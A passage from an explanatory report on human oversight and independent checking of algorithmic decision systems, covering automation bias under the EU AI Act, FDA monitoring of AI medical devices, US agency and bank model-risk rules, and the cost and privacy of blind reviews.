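Authorities can also seek independent evidence in particular cases. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the national market surveillance authority, and can ask that authority to organise technical tests if the documents are not enough. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to appoint independent experts and auditors. That power mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. It excludes medical devices and many systems supplied by police forces and banks. These powers allow investigations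 but don't guarantee that anyone checks a given system regularly.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty to address this bias should not fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, staffing and what employees have to answer for, all of which affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26's requirement for competent and well-supported staff should be read as putting a similar duty on deployers, though the text does not say so.

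Providers may also try to make people aware of automation bias just by adding a paragraph about it to the manual. The Pakistani trial described earlier, in which trained physicians still followed ChatGPT's errors, suggests that this may do little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the measures must actually reduce bias. They also warn that a provider worried about fines could design a system that encourages people to reject its output too often, which would harm deployers and the people they decide about.

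Proving a breach would be hard, because nobody can tell from one wrong decision whether automation bias caused it, and re-creating an office's working conditions for an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the training materials or check time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

People may also disagree about the correct answer. In one example from researchers, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still consider the selection fair. With numbers this small, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

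These difficulties are smaller for an organisation that tests its operators routinely. If a hospital had spent a year planting errors, or hiding the output in randomly chosen cases, it would already have the repeated measurements that a court needs. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers would impose its cost on every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified.

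They also point to a gap in the definition of high-risk. A provider can decide that a system used in a listed area is not high-risk because, for example, it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and isn't meant to influence that assessment without proper review. If automation bias leads people to change their assessments anyway, the exemption rests on a false assumption. The gap is limited because the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which should include most systems that score claimants or borrowers.

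European data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when an employee formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that meeting the AI Act's oversight rules does not exempt a decision from this restriction. If a bank's staff almost always adopt the score, the rate at which they do so could therefore be used as evidence against the bank.

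### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set no general rule for monitoring AI devices comparable to Article 72. In September 2025 it published a request for comment on measuring the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked about performance measures, sources of data, what should trigger a response to a decline, and how users interact with the devices. The FDA stated that the request did not set out regulatory expectations. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, leaving more of that software outside device regulation. The revision affects which tools the FDA oversees rather than how anyone monitors them.

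Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that 9% of registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after launch. The figure comes from a review by Muralidharan and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, of what approval documents report. Some companies may have plans that they haven't published, but a hospital choosing between products can't take those into account.

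Official surveillance also focuses on the wrong kind of failure. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) points out that this surveillance concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths rather than continuing performance. If a tool started missing 30% of tumours instead of 20%, a radiologist would not notice the change on any particular day.

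The FDA collects reports of harm in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the database's reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found many fields missing and others vague, inaccurate or misleading. The reports contained nothing about one of the most important risks, which is that the training data may not resemble the patients on whom hospitals use the device.

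That makes low rates of reported harm hard to interpret. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 5.2% of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to trace. If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the hospital may record the radiologist's error and report nothing about the software.

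Evidence from before launch does not fill the gap. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched trial registries and other public sources and found patient-outcome tests for three of the devices. It could have missed companies' internal research and unregistered trials. It also did not compare AI devices with other medical devices, which may be no better tested.

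### Federal agencies and banks

American federal agencies have a broader set of duties. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, train the people who operate them, and give the people affected a way to appeal. An impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements.

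The reviewer's independence is organisational and only partial, because the reviewer works for the same agency. The memorandum also calls for periodic human review during use, but does not require reviewers to be unaware of the system's output. An agency could comply by having a supervisor read flagged files.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) to subject their models to "effective challenge". The people validating a model should generally be neither its developers nor its users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They also need enough expertise to find its faults and enough influence to get them fixed.

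The guidance treated overrides as a sign that a model was not working as intended or had limitations. It told banks to examine why overrides happened and to track how the overridden cases turned out. If overrides were frequent, or consistently led to better results than the model, the model probably needed revision. Tracking outcomes is much better than counting overrides, because it compares the employee's decision with what happened later.

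For loans, the selective labels problem limits the comparison to overrides in the applicant's favour. If people who got loans this way default no more often than the bank's other borrowers, the model was probably too strict with them.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In a 2022 journal article, Green argues that these rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the rules give a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism of a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that a staff member makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame rather than the vendor or the officials who bought the system.

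Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could use the algorithm.

The evidence on automation bias supports much of this, but not the strongest version of it. Allegheny County's call workers caught some of their tool's worst mistakes, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with software than without it. A policy that relies on operators may therefore work in one office and fail in another, which is a good reason to demand a test in each office, as Green does. His proposal also needs continued testing after approval, because workload, staff and software change.

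### What operators can do that outside checks can't

Outside checks can't replace operators. A blind review may find that 2% of refusals are wrong, but it identifies the wrongly refused claimants only in the files it samples. The others need someone who can look at their case. A caseworker may learn by phone something missing from the data, such as that a claimant's rent doubled because a flatmate moved out.

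Operators can also act at once. A nurse who sees a dosing program recommend ten times the usual amount can ignore it and warn colleagues immediately, whereas the control chart in the earlier example took about four weeks to signal a doubling of errors. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think a system poses a serious risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty depends on people noticing the risk, and the deployer's staff will often be the first to do so.

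People also want someone to answer for a decision. A claimant who is refused can ask a caseworker for reasons and appeal to an official who can reverse the decision. The appeal is only a formality unless the official has enough time, can see the file and is not penalised for disagreeing with the system. An employee who has 30 seconds per case and needs permission to override the system should not be held responsible for what it does.

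These are good reasons to keep operators and give them more authority, though not to use their decisions as the measure of accuracy.

### Cost and privacy

Independent checks take a lot of staff time when an organisation has many systems. The blind review described earlier took about 16 weeks of one person's time. A hospital with 12 algorithms that reviewed each one this way once a year would need about four full-time staff, most of whom would be qualified to do clinical work instead.

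Hospitals that use the same product can share the work of reviewing cases. If 20 hospitals each spent 30 hours reviewing 30 cases, together they would have the 600 cases in the original example. The pooled result would show how the software performs on average but would reveal little about any one site. If each hospital reviewed ten flagged cases, a hospital where 40% of flags were correct could easily get the same result as one where 60% were. A faulty scanner connection at one hospital might go unnoticed unless that hospital also ran quicker checks on its inputs.

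Privacy limits what outsiders can see. To judge a benefit claim properly, a reviewer may need bank statements, medical letters and details of other people in the household, and removing the claimant's name doesn't make such a file anonymous. Checking for discrimination may require even more sensitive facts, such as ethnicity or health. The Omnibus made this easier in the EU by allowing deployers as well as providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

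A hospital can do much of the work without sending files anywhere. Its own blind reviewers can judge the cases, and it can send a registry only the number of flagged and unflagged cases, how many of each the reviewers judged, and how many they found positive. Those six figures are enough to estimate sensitivity and positive predictive value. The registry would have to trust the hospital's figures, but an auditor could visit to check them. The auditor would draw a few of the reviewed cases at random and have them judged again on the hospital's own computers, as Gujarat's inspectors went back to remeasure the chimneys.
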